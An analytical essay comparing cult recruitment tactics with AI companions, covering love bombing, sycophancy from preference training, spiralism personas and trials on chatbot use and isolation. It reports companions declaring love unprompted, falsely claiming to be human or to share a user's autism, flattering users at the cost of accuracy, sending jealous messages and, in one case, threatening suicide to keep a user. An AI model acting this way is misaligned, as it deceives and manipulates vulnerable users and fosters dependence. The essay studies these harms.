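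Asking what the affection is for, and what happens to it when the other person says no, helps distinguish love bombing from courtship. A suitor generally wants the relationship itself, whereas the recruiters at the bus stop wanted a relationship with Molko as a means to something they had not mentioned. That they might also have liked him doesn't settle whether this was love bombing. The purpose can belong more to the organisation than to the individual recruiter. Galanti wanted to believe that the members at Camp K liked her but could not tell how honest they were with her. She thought that if they were mainly trying to recruit her, it was because they believed this would help save her soul, and she called them both victims and victimisers.

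A woman who has just moved to a town visits a church. Six people introduce themselves, someone remembers her name the following week, and a family asks her to lunch. They would like her to join, and she knows it. If they still stop to chat in the supermarket after she tells them she prefers the church down the road, this is not love bombing, even if the first Sunday was overwhelming and the church had a rota of official greeters.

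Truthdig's *Jesus 'Love-Bombs' You* applies the term to an evangelism course that told students which emotional words to use in their testimonies and to keep a small Bible hidden until the right moment. The course is closer to Boonville because the students conceal the purpose of their friendliness. But concealment can't be essential to love bombing, since Camp K was open about its name and Galanti still felt drawn in. The town church differs mainly because its members stay affectionate after someone refuses them, and a newcomer can't be sure of that until somebody refuses.

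Richardson would object to any such distinction. He argues that group influence operates everywhere, so there is no scientific ground for singling out new religions. He is right that the same psychology is at work in both churches. But the distinction is a moral one about how people use affection, and it applies equally to an old religion, a sales team or a husband.

The other hard case is a man who sets up an AI companion and writes in its profile that she adores him. He knows he is getting adoring messages because he asked for them, so this resembles rereading a favourite romance more than the love bombing at Boonville. But *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), which proposes hypotheses without testing them, distinguishes between serving what a person wants now and serving what he wants for himself overall. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and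 also want to quit. Similarly, a man who asks for adoration when he is lonely may also want to be lonely less often.

He chose a character who loves him, but he may not have chosen a question at the end of every message to keep him typing, or an offer of a paid upgrade at a tender moment. If the company uses the character's affection to get something from him that he would otherwise refuse, this meets the definition of love bombing, even though he asked for the affection.

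### AI companions and early declarations of love

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed sixteen people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. The interviews lasted 66 minutes on average. Participants could then post screenshots from their chat histories in response to thirteen prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation. Thirteen participants did so, including one who shared an entire history. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Six participants had formed theirs with a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and the others had mostly used companion apps.

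Several of the relationships escalated quickly, and participants said the AI made the first move. One woman using Claude and Gemini received an essay that ended with thanks to "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, the AI asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. A Character.AI persona told another woman that she was the most important person in its life and more or less proposed. A man using ChatGPT set up a scene with separate bedrooms, but the character climbed into his bed unprompted.

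The companions constantly praised participants and agreed with them. When one participant said that she gave up easily, her companion replied that backing away was self-protection and "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. Another woman liked talking to hers because it always said that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. A third participant, a man, felt that his family did not understand his autism. His companion claimed that it was autistic too and that its family had hated it. He thought the $40 he paid was worth it.

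Many companions also claimed to be real. One woman's DeepSeek companion wrote that its existence was "simply the truth". Another participant, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photograph of where she was, and it recommended a Hunan restaurant it said it had visited with colleagues on a business trip. She found the restaurant and felt less lonely, although she knew the companion's trip was invented, much as Galanti enjoyed compliments she had already seen through.

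Some of the messages were demands. One companion repeatedly asked a woman every morning whether she really loved it. Another woman was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent notifications asking why she was with him and saying "I could be better". In the worst case, a Character.AI persona criticised a woman's dress before a party and called her an idiot. When she tried to end the relationship, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She left, and was afraid to try another AI relationship.

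A study of sixteen people can show that these things happen, but not how often. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, which favours unusual experiences. Participants also chose which excerpts to share, and people are more likely to choose a striking message than a dull one.

The paper's evidence does not fully support its claim that companies design companions to hold on to users. Transcripts show what a system wrote but not why. A user created the persona that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. A jealous message might come from a profile like that, from romantic fiction in the training data, or from a company's wish to keep people chatting. Knox and colleagues list training data and commercial incentives among the possible causes of such traits, and interviews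 with users can't show which cause was responsible. Not every message encouraged users to stay, either. When one woman told her Replika that she wanted to go out and meet people, it encouraged her to go, although it added that she would always have it.

In January 2025 three campaign groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission against the company behind Replika. They alleged that the company marketed Replika deceptively and that the app's design encouraged emotional dependence, partly through emotionally intimate messages sent early on to get users attached. The alleged tactic is close to Singer's description, with a company in place of the leadership. But a complaint is only a request for an investigation, so it adds little to what is known about how Replika affects people.

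### How training for approval produces flattery

A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone planning it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so its replies score higher. Suppose people choose an agreeable reply over an equally accurate but blunter one 55% of the time. Under the standard formula, the reward model scores the agreeable reply higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

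Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreeable replies, such as this 55–45 split, into a strong tendency in the chatbot. It pushes the chatbot towards replies that score higher, while a penalty limits how far it can drift from its starting point. If the weight on the penalty is β, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of an agreeable reply by (55/45)^(1/β). With even odds at the start and β at 0.1, the agreeable reply ends up about seven times as likely as the blunt one. These numbers are made up to illustrate the effect.

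Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined human preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, more sycophantic. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May, OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Results from automated tests and trials with users had been good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released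 the update anyway.

Sycophancy continued after one update was withdrawn. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's replies more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trains on ratings or return visits would reward sycophancy. Newer models have since surpassed all eleven, and the 50% figure may not hold for them.

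Unlike love bombing, sycophancy need not come early or aim at attachment. A model can tell a stranger that his business plan is brilliant in their only conversation. In a long relationship, though, the user would find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Affection that never becomes conditional

At Boonville, affection made people want to stay and rewarded them for going along with the group. Affection can make people want to stay even if no one ever withdraws it. Galanti became attached to two women in two and a half days during which everyone was nice to her. The church needed several members to look after each guest, while an AI companion can be just as attentive every evening for years. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, which varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship, is a better test of this attachment than these personal accounts.

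Rewarding compliance is different, because approval can steer someone only if some choices earn more of it than others. A companion that tells a man he is right to quit his job, but would also have told him he was right to keep it, makes him more confident in whatever he was already inclined to do without steering him towards either choice. This can do real damage, as it might for the woman who learned that giving up was smart, but the damage is more like a bad adviser's than a controlling husband's. A company that later wanted to steer her would still have an advantage, because she had already begun to seek the companion's judgement.

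Some companions do withdraw affection. The same woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to work to win him back. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. Arguments used them up quickly, and she then had to pay to keep trying to make up with him.

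## Incremental commitment

The Unification Church moved guests from feeling liked to full-time membership through a series of invitations, each for a slightly larger commitment than the last. David Molko, who had only agreed to dinner, eventually gave the church $6,000. In London, the church invited people to workshops lasting two days, then seven, then twenty-one.

None of these steps looks decisive, because people tend to compare each one with the last and not with where they started. A man who has just finished a seven-day workshop is deciding whether to spend three more weeks. No one ever asks him to give up his job for a preacher he has never heard of, but by the end of the three weeks his employer may have replaced him, which makes his resignation mostly a formality.

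A sequence like this also filters people, and from outside it is hard to tell filtering from persuasion. Suppose the invitations change no one's mind, and 45% of the remaining guests accept each one because they like what they have seen so far. After four invitations, about 4% of the original guests are left, the same share of Barker's London guests who were still full-time members after two years. To find out whether small steps change people, researchers have to assign those steps at random. Psychologists have done this for requests, effort and public statements, three ways in which one step could lead to the next.

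### Small requests

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house to list every product in it. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed to the visit, compared with 22% of those who got only the second call. Among women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked them, 33% agreed to the visit.

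In a second experiment, the large request was to put up a big, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden. Only 17% of people agreed with no earlier request. Among householders whom someone else had asked two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, 76% agreed to the big one. Even when the earlier favour was signing a petition to keep California beautiful, about 47% agreed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. This would explain why they were also more likely to agree to a request from a different organisation for a different cause.

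Later experiments mostly found a much smaller effect. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) pooled the studies and found that nearly half showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Other meta-analyses put the average correlation between getting the small request and agreeing to the large one at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds, for example, to 57 or 58 people in a hundred agreeing to the large request after getting the small one, compared with 42 or 43 without it. Freedman and Fraser's figures give correlations of about 0.3 for the household search and 0.6 for the two matching signs, so their experiments are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

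These studies involve one small favour followed by one larger favour, over a few days or weeks. Nobody has run a randomised experiment with ten steps that ends with someone leaving a job, and it is unclear whether ten small effects would add up or whether people would start to refuse. The research does make it plausible that, early in the sequence, attending a dinner makes someone somewhat more likely to attend a weekend event.

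### Effort already spent

Once someone has taken a step, what they sacrificed for it may change how they see it. In his theory of cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger proposed that people find it unpleasant to hold two beliefs that clash, and that they change whichever is easier to change. A woman who has sold flowers in the rain for three weeks cannot take back that time, so she may decide that the work matters.

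Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, tested this on college women who had volunteered for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, while others read something much milder. They all then heard a recording of the group that the experimenters had made as dull as they could. The women who had taken the embarrassing test rated the discussion about a fifth higher than those who had taken the mild one.

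The evidence for the theory has since weakened. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) tested it with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay arguing against their own view. Half of them were told they could refuse, and the rest were just instructed to write it. If dissonance were responsible for changing people's minds, those who believed they had chosen to write the essay should have changed theirs more, because they could not blame anyone else for it. They did not, but both groups ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who had written about something neutral.

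The replication did not include a severe initiation, so Aronson and Mills could still be right about effort, but it does remove support from the general theory usually cited to explain their result. It also leaves open the simpler possibility that arguing for a view moves people towards it a little, whether or not they chose to argue for it. Groups that get newcomers to give testimonies may be relying on this effect.

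### Public commitment and failed prophecy

A commitment that other people know about may be harder to take back. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, had students judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give the wrong answer. Students who had already written down and signed their own judgement went along with the others much less often than students who had written nothing. Writing a judgement on a pad and then wiping it clean reduced conformity less. In this experiment, commitment helped people resist a group. A new member who has told her parents and her employer about her faith is in the reverse position, because the group wanted her to make the statement she would have to take back.

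For nearly seventy years, the best-known evidence about costly public commitment came from a small flying-saucer group. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, said beings from space had warned her of a flood on 21 December 1954. Some of her followers gave up jobs or possessions. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter sent observers to join the group secretly. They reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that when no flood came, the followers who had waited together became much keener to win converts. They argued that these people had given up too much to admit the mistake, and that each convert would make the belief seem sounder.

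In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that this was false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew it. The group had been recruiting before the predicted date. Afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered. Henry Riecken let members treat him as a spiritual authority, and observers supplied fake psychic messages.

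Kelly's argument is strong because it relies on the researchers' own notes, but it does not show that people abandon beliefs they have given up a lot for when those beliefs fail. Martin herself went back to relaying messages from space and continued for decades under the name Sister Thedra. *Prophecy Fails Again* (Hardyck and Braden, 1962) describes a Pentecostal group whose members spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They came out with their faith intact and made no particular effort to convert anyone. People who have given up a lot for a belief sometimes keep it after it fails, but there is now little reason to think that failure generally makes them try harder to spread it.

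### What people commit to a chatbot

Chatbot users don't have to raise money by selling flowers, as members of some high-demand groups have done, but they can still give a chatbot their time and money and confide in it, and its messages can suggest things for them to do.

Some people who became absorbed in conversations with a chatbot first used it for ordinary tasks. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter who started using ChatGPT to outline screenplays during her master's degree. In the spring of 2025 the conversations changed, and she spent two months absorbed in them. FlowingData's *when ai chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a teacher whose partner of seven years first used ChatGPT to organise his day. Within four or five weeks, she said, he was crying over messages in which it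 called him a "spiral starchild", and he "would listen to the bot over me". Organising a day with a chatbot doesn't look like a first step towards this, and it doesn't lead there for almost everyone who does it.

Following many users over time is a better way to find out whether attachment usually grows. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, then had 110 of them talk once a week to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1 and instructed to listen, respond and keep its replies short. After each session, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales, using the same questions they had answered about their own companion. Eighty-four completed all four weeks.

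| How far the new chatbot fell short of the user's own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intimacy of what the user disclosed | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Expected distress at losing it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Attachment fell in the second week and then recovered to about where it had started, so it did not grow steadily. Hwang and colleagues fitted a curve to the dip and recovery and predicted that two to four more sessions would close the gap for most measures, but four weeks of data are too few to support that prediction. Disclosure fits incremental commitment better, because people told the chatbot more intimate things as the weeks went on. The chatbot did not have to ask for them in any particular order.

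Even the change in disclosure is uncertain. The participants already had companions, and their feelings about those strongly predicted their feelings about the new one. About a quarter dropped out, and if these were the people who liked it least, the averages would have risen even if no one had changed. Results also depend on the technology. In *Can We Be Friends with Mitsuku?* (2021), Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk seven times over three weeks to an older chatbot that relied on scripted replies. Feelings of friendship and intimacy declined, apparently as the novelty wore off. A current model that remembers earlier conversations gives people more reason to continue.

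Neither study included a large request. The romantic escalation that Chen and Hiniker's participants described also consisted mostly of feelings and words. The clearest reports of chatbot users taking on work for an AI persona come from stranger cases.

### Spiralism

The software engineer Adele Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become delusional. She found a pattern she thought was broader than psychosis. From early April 2025, users reported that ChatGPT had "awakened" or that a being had emerged in it. Most of these cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o.

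A typical user then wrote an introductory post on behalf of the persona, including the persona's own long statement about its consciousness. The user gradually stopped posting about earlier interests. The user and persona commented as a pair, which users called a "dyad", and ended their comments with a joint signature, a title and a string of symbols. Spirals, recursion and self-awareness were constant themes, and the loose set of beliefs became known as spiralism.

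Users then took on a shared mission. They published "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which store enough about a persona to recreate it in another model. They set up subreddits, Discord servers and websites, posted manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. They openly intended many of the manifestos to end up in the training data of future models. By the summer, some accounts consisted almost entirely of text that users had pasted from their chatbots. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), Lopez's later account, quotes a user who joked that people had become "copy and paste bots".

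This is the closest parallel so far to the sequence that led guests from a dinner to a job selling flowers. Reading a message requires no commitment, posting it under one's own account requires a little, and running a community takes up evenings. The comparison is limited because Lopez could see what people posted but usually not whether they had lost work, money or friends. She thought most of the personas were harmful, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, but she also found cases that seemed benign. In the field guide *Spiralware*, Pollak, who studies AI-associated delusions, considers it an important insight that psychosis was the exception.

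### How far Lopez's cases go

Lopez collected her cases by hand. When a reader asked for numbers, she had recorded 115 and had many more still to record. She guessed that between 2,000 and some tens of thousands of people were affected. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports a later estimate from her of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. ChatGPT had about 190 million daily users by the figure Lopez used, so 10,000 would be about one in 19,000 of them. But she could only count people who posted, and most internet users post very little.

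CivAI's article says that about 30% of cases went on to a project. But Lopez found the cases through public posts, so everybody in the sample had already taken the step of posting in public. The figure does not show how many users who have a strange conversation with a chatbot go on to a project, and that share must be far lower.

The sequence is a composite. Lopez arranged the phases by month partly for the sake of the narrative, and says their timing and order varied a lot between cases. She found very few transcripts, and the only one that seemed to cover the whole story doesn't look very gradual. The user began with a seed prompt, the persona appeared at once, and he says the change happened within 24 hours, although the conversation runs to about 100,000 words over several weeks. A person who pastes in a prompt that promises to awaken an AI takes a fairly large step before the model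 writes anything.

The causes are even harder to establish. Lopez names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of similar, unaffected Reddit users. The timing suggests that the model contributed. GPT-4o had been available for almost a year before the sudden rise, which followed an update on 27 March 2025. The memory feature introduced on 10 April may have helped sustain it. Posting fell after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, although the company restored it within days, and TechRepublic reports another sharp drop when the model was retired in February 2026. Interest in most online movements also fades, so the model's removal may not explain all of the decline.

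One reader of Lopez's post argued that the missions need no theory of parasites, because people who sincerely believe they have met a suffering, sentient being are acting out of ordinary altruism, however mistaken, when they post on its behalf. Lopez accepted that many of these people had good motives but thought the personas had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Another reader suspected that the sense of importance came first and the chatbot reinforced it. Without transcripts from the beginning of each case, it is impossible to tell which happened more often.

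In *A Religion With No Church*, a commentary on reporting by The Verge, Brinsa (2026) says that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Some believers did form real communities, and The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone on those who worked together on Reddit and Discord. But much of the audience for one dyad was other dyads, whose users pasted in replies from their own chatbots. A recruiter in such a movement therefore gets very few recruits. The lack of readers matters less for the effect on the person posting, because Deutsch and Gerard's students became harder to sway just by signing a piece of paper.

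Even so, not everyone who committed publicly stayed committed. About half of the accounts that Lopez tracked had stopped posting about spirals by March 2026. One user published an apology for all his earlier posts. Another had believed for six months that an AI might be conscious, but abandoned the whole framework after a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the claims. If effort justification and public commitment were as strong as their reputation, six months of effort and a public record should have made that very difficult. One reason they were weaker here may be that the chatbot had written most of the manifestos, whereas participants in the 39-laboratory study, whose views did move, had written their essays themselves.

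### Planned steps and drift

Somebody at Boonville knew what the later invitations would be, and people now sell chatbots in much the same way. Pollak describes the Architect, a chatbot based on the writings of Robert Edward Grant, an entrepreneur and mystic with about 700,000 Instagram followers. It began as a free custom version of ChatGPT, moved to Grant's own messaging platform and then became a premium feature on a streaming service. In May 2026 Grant led a paid pilgrimage to Stonehenge and Glastonbury, where followers consulted the Architect on a phone. Another app, Oversoul, moves users through the ranks of Seeker, Adept, Conscious and Awakened. People designed the steps in both cases, and anyone can see when the next one costs more.

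Most spiral cases look more like unplanned drift, in which the user and the model each build naturally on the other's last message. For example, a man asks ChatGPT whether it ever gets lonely. The reply is slightly more wistful than the question, so he asks what it would want if it could want things. It answers that it would like him to remember it, and he offers to save the conversation. A week later he asks how to protect it.

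The same chatbot might affect two people very differently. Suppose its reply is always 1.2 times as extreme as the message it answers, and a sceptical user carries 70% of that intensity into his next message. Each exchange then multiplies the intensity by 0.84, and the strange idea soon fades. If another user carries 90% into his next message, each exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.08, and after thirty exchanges the conversation is ten times as extreme as when it started. These numbers are invented, but in any process of this kind, a modest difference between users or a small update to a model can determine whether an idea fades or grows more extreme.

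In Anthropic research described by TechRepublic, emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved openly available models away from their usual assistant persona much more than coding and writing tasks did. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced users' beliefs in the delusional conversations studied. A June 2026 review proposed an "amplification spiral" in which a chatbot mirrors a user's language, becomes more personal and validates unsupported beliefs. The review presents this as a hypothesis that still needs clinical testing.

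A reader who commented on Lopez's post described the experience as a user. This person had wanted to study AI personas and passed transcripts between several models. From April to late June 2025, the commenter was in a state that other readers recognised as mania, and largely accepted that description. Knowing about the phenomenon did not protect the commenter enough, much as recognising love bombing did not stop Galanti from enjoying it. The commenter now gets out of such a state by repeating "the moon is cheese" as a reminder that the AI will agree with anything.

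Lopez found people with very different interests posting about spirals, which drift alone would not explain. If the model only amplified what each user brought, a gardener and a programmer would be expected to drift towards different obsessions. Users copying each other's seeds could account for part of the similarity, but Lopez also produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the posts appeared. Some models therefore seem to already have a tendency towards these themes, which long personal conversations bring out. Such a tendency can move a conversation in one direction without anyone having chosen the steps.

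Lopez considered that some personas might be pursuing their own goals, but thought that most of the behaviour had most likely emerged without malice. Her cases cannot rule out planning by a model. Researchers could test for it by running the same model with many simulated users and checking whether its requests grow even when the user shows no interest. A model following a plan should keep returning to the next step, as the members at Boonville did whenever Molko asked about the bus. If the requests grow through drift, they should stop growing when the user stops responding to them.

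Safety tests that score one reply at a time could miss either kind. In May 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety-relevant conversations to help it recognise such patterns.

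## Isolation from other people

A person who changes in small steps often can't tell how much they have changed. Isolation cuts them off from people who can tell, such as a sister or an old friend who remembers what they were like a year ago.

Isolation means losing either contact with outsiders or trust in them. A controlling party can cause it by barring contact, by discrediting outsiders, or by crowding them out, which means taking up so much of the person's time that little is left for anyone else. Suppose Maria's partner wants her to stop having dinner with her sister. He could take her car keys on Fridays, tell her that her sister laughs at her, or cook something wonderful every Friday at seven, so that Maria keeps meaning to see her sister but never does. Crowding out is hard to recognise as control because new couples often crowd out their friends without meaning any harm.

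### How groups and abusive partners isolate people

At Jonestown, the settlement that Peoples Temple built in the jungle of Guyana, leaders censored letters and held members' passports. Most high-demand groups have far less power than that. Guests at Boonville could take a bus back to San Francisco. An abusive man can often isolate someone in his household more than these groups can, because he may control the money, the car and the telephone.

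Discrediting a person's friends and family takes less effort than keeping them away, because she then avoids them herself. The Church of Scientology calls someone it considers hostile a "suppressive person", and members may "disconnect" from such people, including their own parents. The church says each member decides this freely, while many former members say they had little choice. In abusive relationships, a man may tell his wife that her friends are a bad influence and also tell her friends that she is unstable, which makes them less likely to believe her when she asks for help.

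The packed days at Boonville left people little time to call home, so nobody had to forbid it. A partner who phones every hour or demands a log of every meal takes up a woman's time and attention in a similar way.

Each of these methods makes the others easier. Once Maria has missed a birthday and two Christmases, her sister really is annoyed with her, and the story that her sister dislikes her becomes more believable.

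### What an outside voice changes

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) provides some of the best laboratory evidence on judgement. Students did the same kind of line-judging task as in Deutsch and Gerard's study, after several of Asch's confederates had all given the same wrong answer aloud. The students went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people almost never made such mistakes without the pressure. When one other person in the room answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of that level. Errors rose again if this ally left partway through, but they rose more if the ally stayed and joined the majority. This hints that turning someone against her sister could do more damage than moving her away from her sister, though the students had little at stake in judging the length of a line.

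Sullivan and Bybee (1999), in *Reducing Violence Using Community-Based Advocacy for Women With Abusive Partners*, randomly assigned 278 women who had been in a shelter to ten weeks with a trained advocate or to no such help. Over the next two years, more than twice as many of the women with an advocate experienced no violence. They also reported more social support. Because assignment was random, having more friends to begin with doesn't explain the difference. But the advocates gave practical help as well as an outside view, so the trial can't show which of the two mattered. Isolation takes away both, since a woman who has lost touch with her family has no relatives to tell her that her husband's rules are strange or to give her a place to stay if she leaves.

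The evidence from high-demand groups is weaker. Few prisoners stayed converted after their release, which fits the theory, but turnover was also high in the Unification Church, where members still lived among fellow believers. Members are also often lonely before they join, as Chris Edwards was, so a researcher who finds that they have few outside friends can't assume that the group is the cause.

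### What a chatbot can and can't do

A chatbot can't take away users' car keys, and they can phone their families on the same device they use to chat with it. An assistant that manages someone's email could in principle hide an invitation, but the main allegations against chatbots concern what they wrote. Some AI companions have objected to users spending time with other people, as participants told Chen and Hiniker, but users could ignore the objections and go out.

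A chatbot could isolate a user by discrediting other people or by taking up the time the user would spend with them. Unlike a friend, who eventually has to sleep or go to work, it can keep replying for as long as the user keeps typing. Jacob Irwin, who is suing OpenAI, used ChatGPT ten to fifteen times a day at first. According to his lawsuit, as reported by Good Morning America, he later sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC that constant flattery can convince people they don't need anyone else's input, so they spend less time with those who could bring them back to reality.

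Someone who sends a message every two minutes has little time for family. Two trials provide evidence on whether ordinary use also takes people away from each other.

### Trials of daily use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. A questionnaire measured how much participants socialised with family and friends on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average at the start was 3.23.

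By the end of the trial, participants were socialising slightly less and were slightly less lonely. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

Comparisons between the assigned groups are better evidence about cause, but they show little effect on socialising. People assigned the expressive voice tended to socialise slightly more than those assigned text, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

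These comparisons adjust for how long each person talked to the chatbot each day, so they are a poor test of crowding out, which would happen through longer chatbot use. People used the expressive voice longer than text, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and the voice did cause that increase. However, about two extra minutes a day are unlikely to make anyone lose a friend.

The more worrying results concern heavy use. Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Those who talked longer ended the month socialising less, lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. That adjustment can't account for events during the month. If a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, she may see fewer people and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing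 the other. The link between longer use and less socialising was stronger with the neutral voice than with text, and weaker with impersonal topics than with a free choice of topic. These comparisons have the same problem, because they also depend on how long people chose to talk.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The researchers verified this with time-stamped screenshots, and 155 people finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that covers friendships, family and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The researchers classed 31 of the 78 Replika users as vulnerable, based on measures such as loneliness,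 self-esteem and mental health. These users reported no larger effects than the others.

One result could even suggest the opposite of isolation. After a week, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks but was no longer significant by day 21. The questions did not specify whose company, so Replika may have made people miss their friends or want more Replika. The second explanation fits badly with the results of a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial. Of the 65 Replika users who responded, 14 had kept using the app, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players who had kept up their game.

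People who attributed more of a mind to Replika thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. Their social health scores did not show this, so their impression may reflect how much they liked the chatbot.

With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only fairly large differences, of nearly half a standard deviation. But another trial supports the same conclusion. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people had daily social or emotional conversations with a chatbot and 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot and also came to like spending time with other people more.

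Together, these trials make it unlikely that ten minutes a day with a chatbot draws most people away from their friends within a month. They don't show what happens to someone like Irwin, because even the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Assigning people to spend four hours a day with an AI companion would be hard to justify, but researchers could recruit people who already do so, pay a random half of them to cut down, and see whether that half starts spending more time with other people.

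### What users write to their companions

Chat logs allow researchers to study longer and more voluntary relationships. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out those that were only role-play. Their taxonomy has 14 types of emotional overreliance behaviour, which concern how someone relies on the AI, and 35 types of relational harm, which concern what happens to the person through the relationship. Three to five people read each transcript, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority accepted.

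| What the annotators found | Transcripts out of 114 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any overreliance behaviour | 72 | 63.2% |
| The user treats the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 50.9% |
| Any relational harm | 12 | 10.5% |
| The user says the AI understands or supports them in a way people don't | 5 | 4.4% |
| The user says they have less need of other people | 5 | 4.4% |

The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it first appears because it includes mild behaviour. One user asked an AI for stories about its life as a spy and offered to listen, which counted as treating it as a genuine companion. Telling the AI about a personal problem could also count. Fewer than one in ten user messages contained any of the 14 behaviours, and five transcripts accounted for 61% of the messages that did. Few statements bore directly on isolation. Among the harms, the annotators recorded one instance of "displacement"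 and one divorce.

Isolation could still be more common than this suggests. People who have stopped seeing their friends may never mention it to a chatbot. Many of the transcripts were also too short to show a gradual change. Only 63 users' records had usable dates, and half of those covered about two and a half hours or less. The overreliance labels describe what users wrote, so they don't measure how often a chatbot criticized someone's family.

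Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether openly available language models could find these behaviours automatically. The models did well on 12 of the 14 types, including claims that the AI was better than other people, but they missed all five statements about needing other people less. Five is a very small sample, but a company relying on such a detector today would probably miss some of the plainest signs of isolation.

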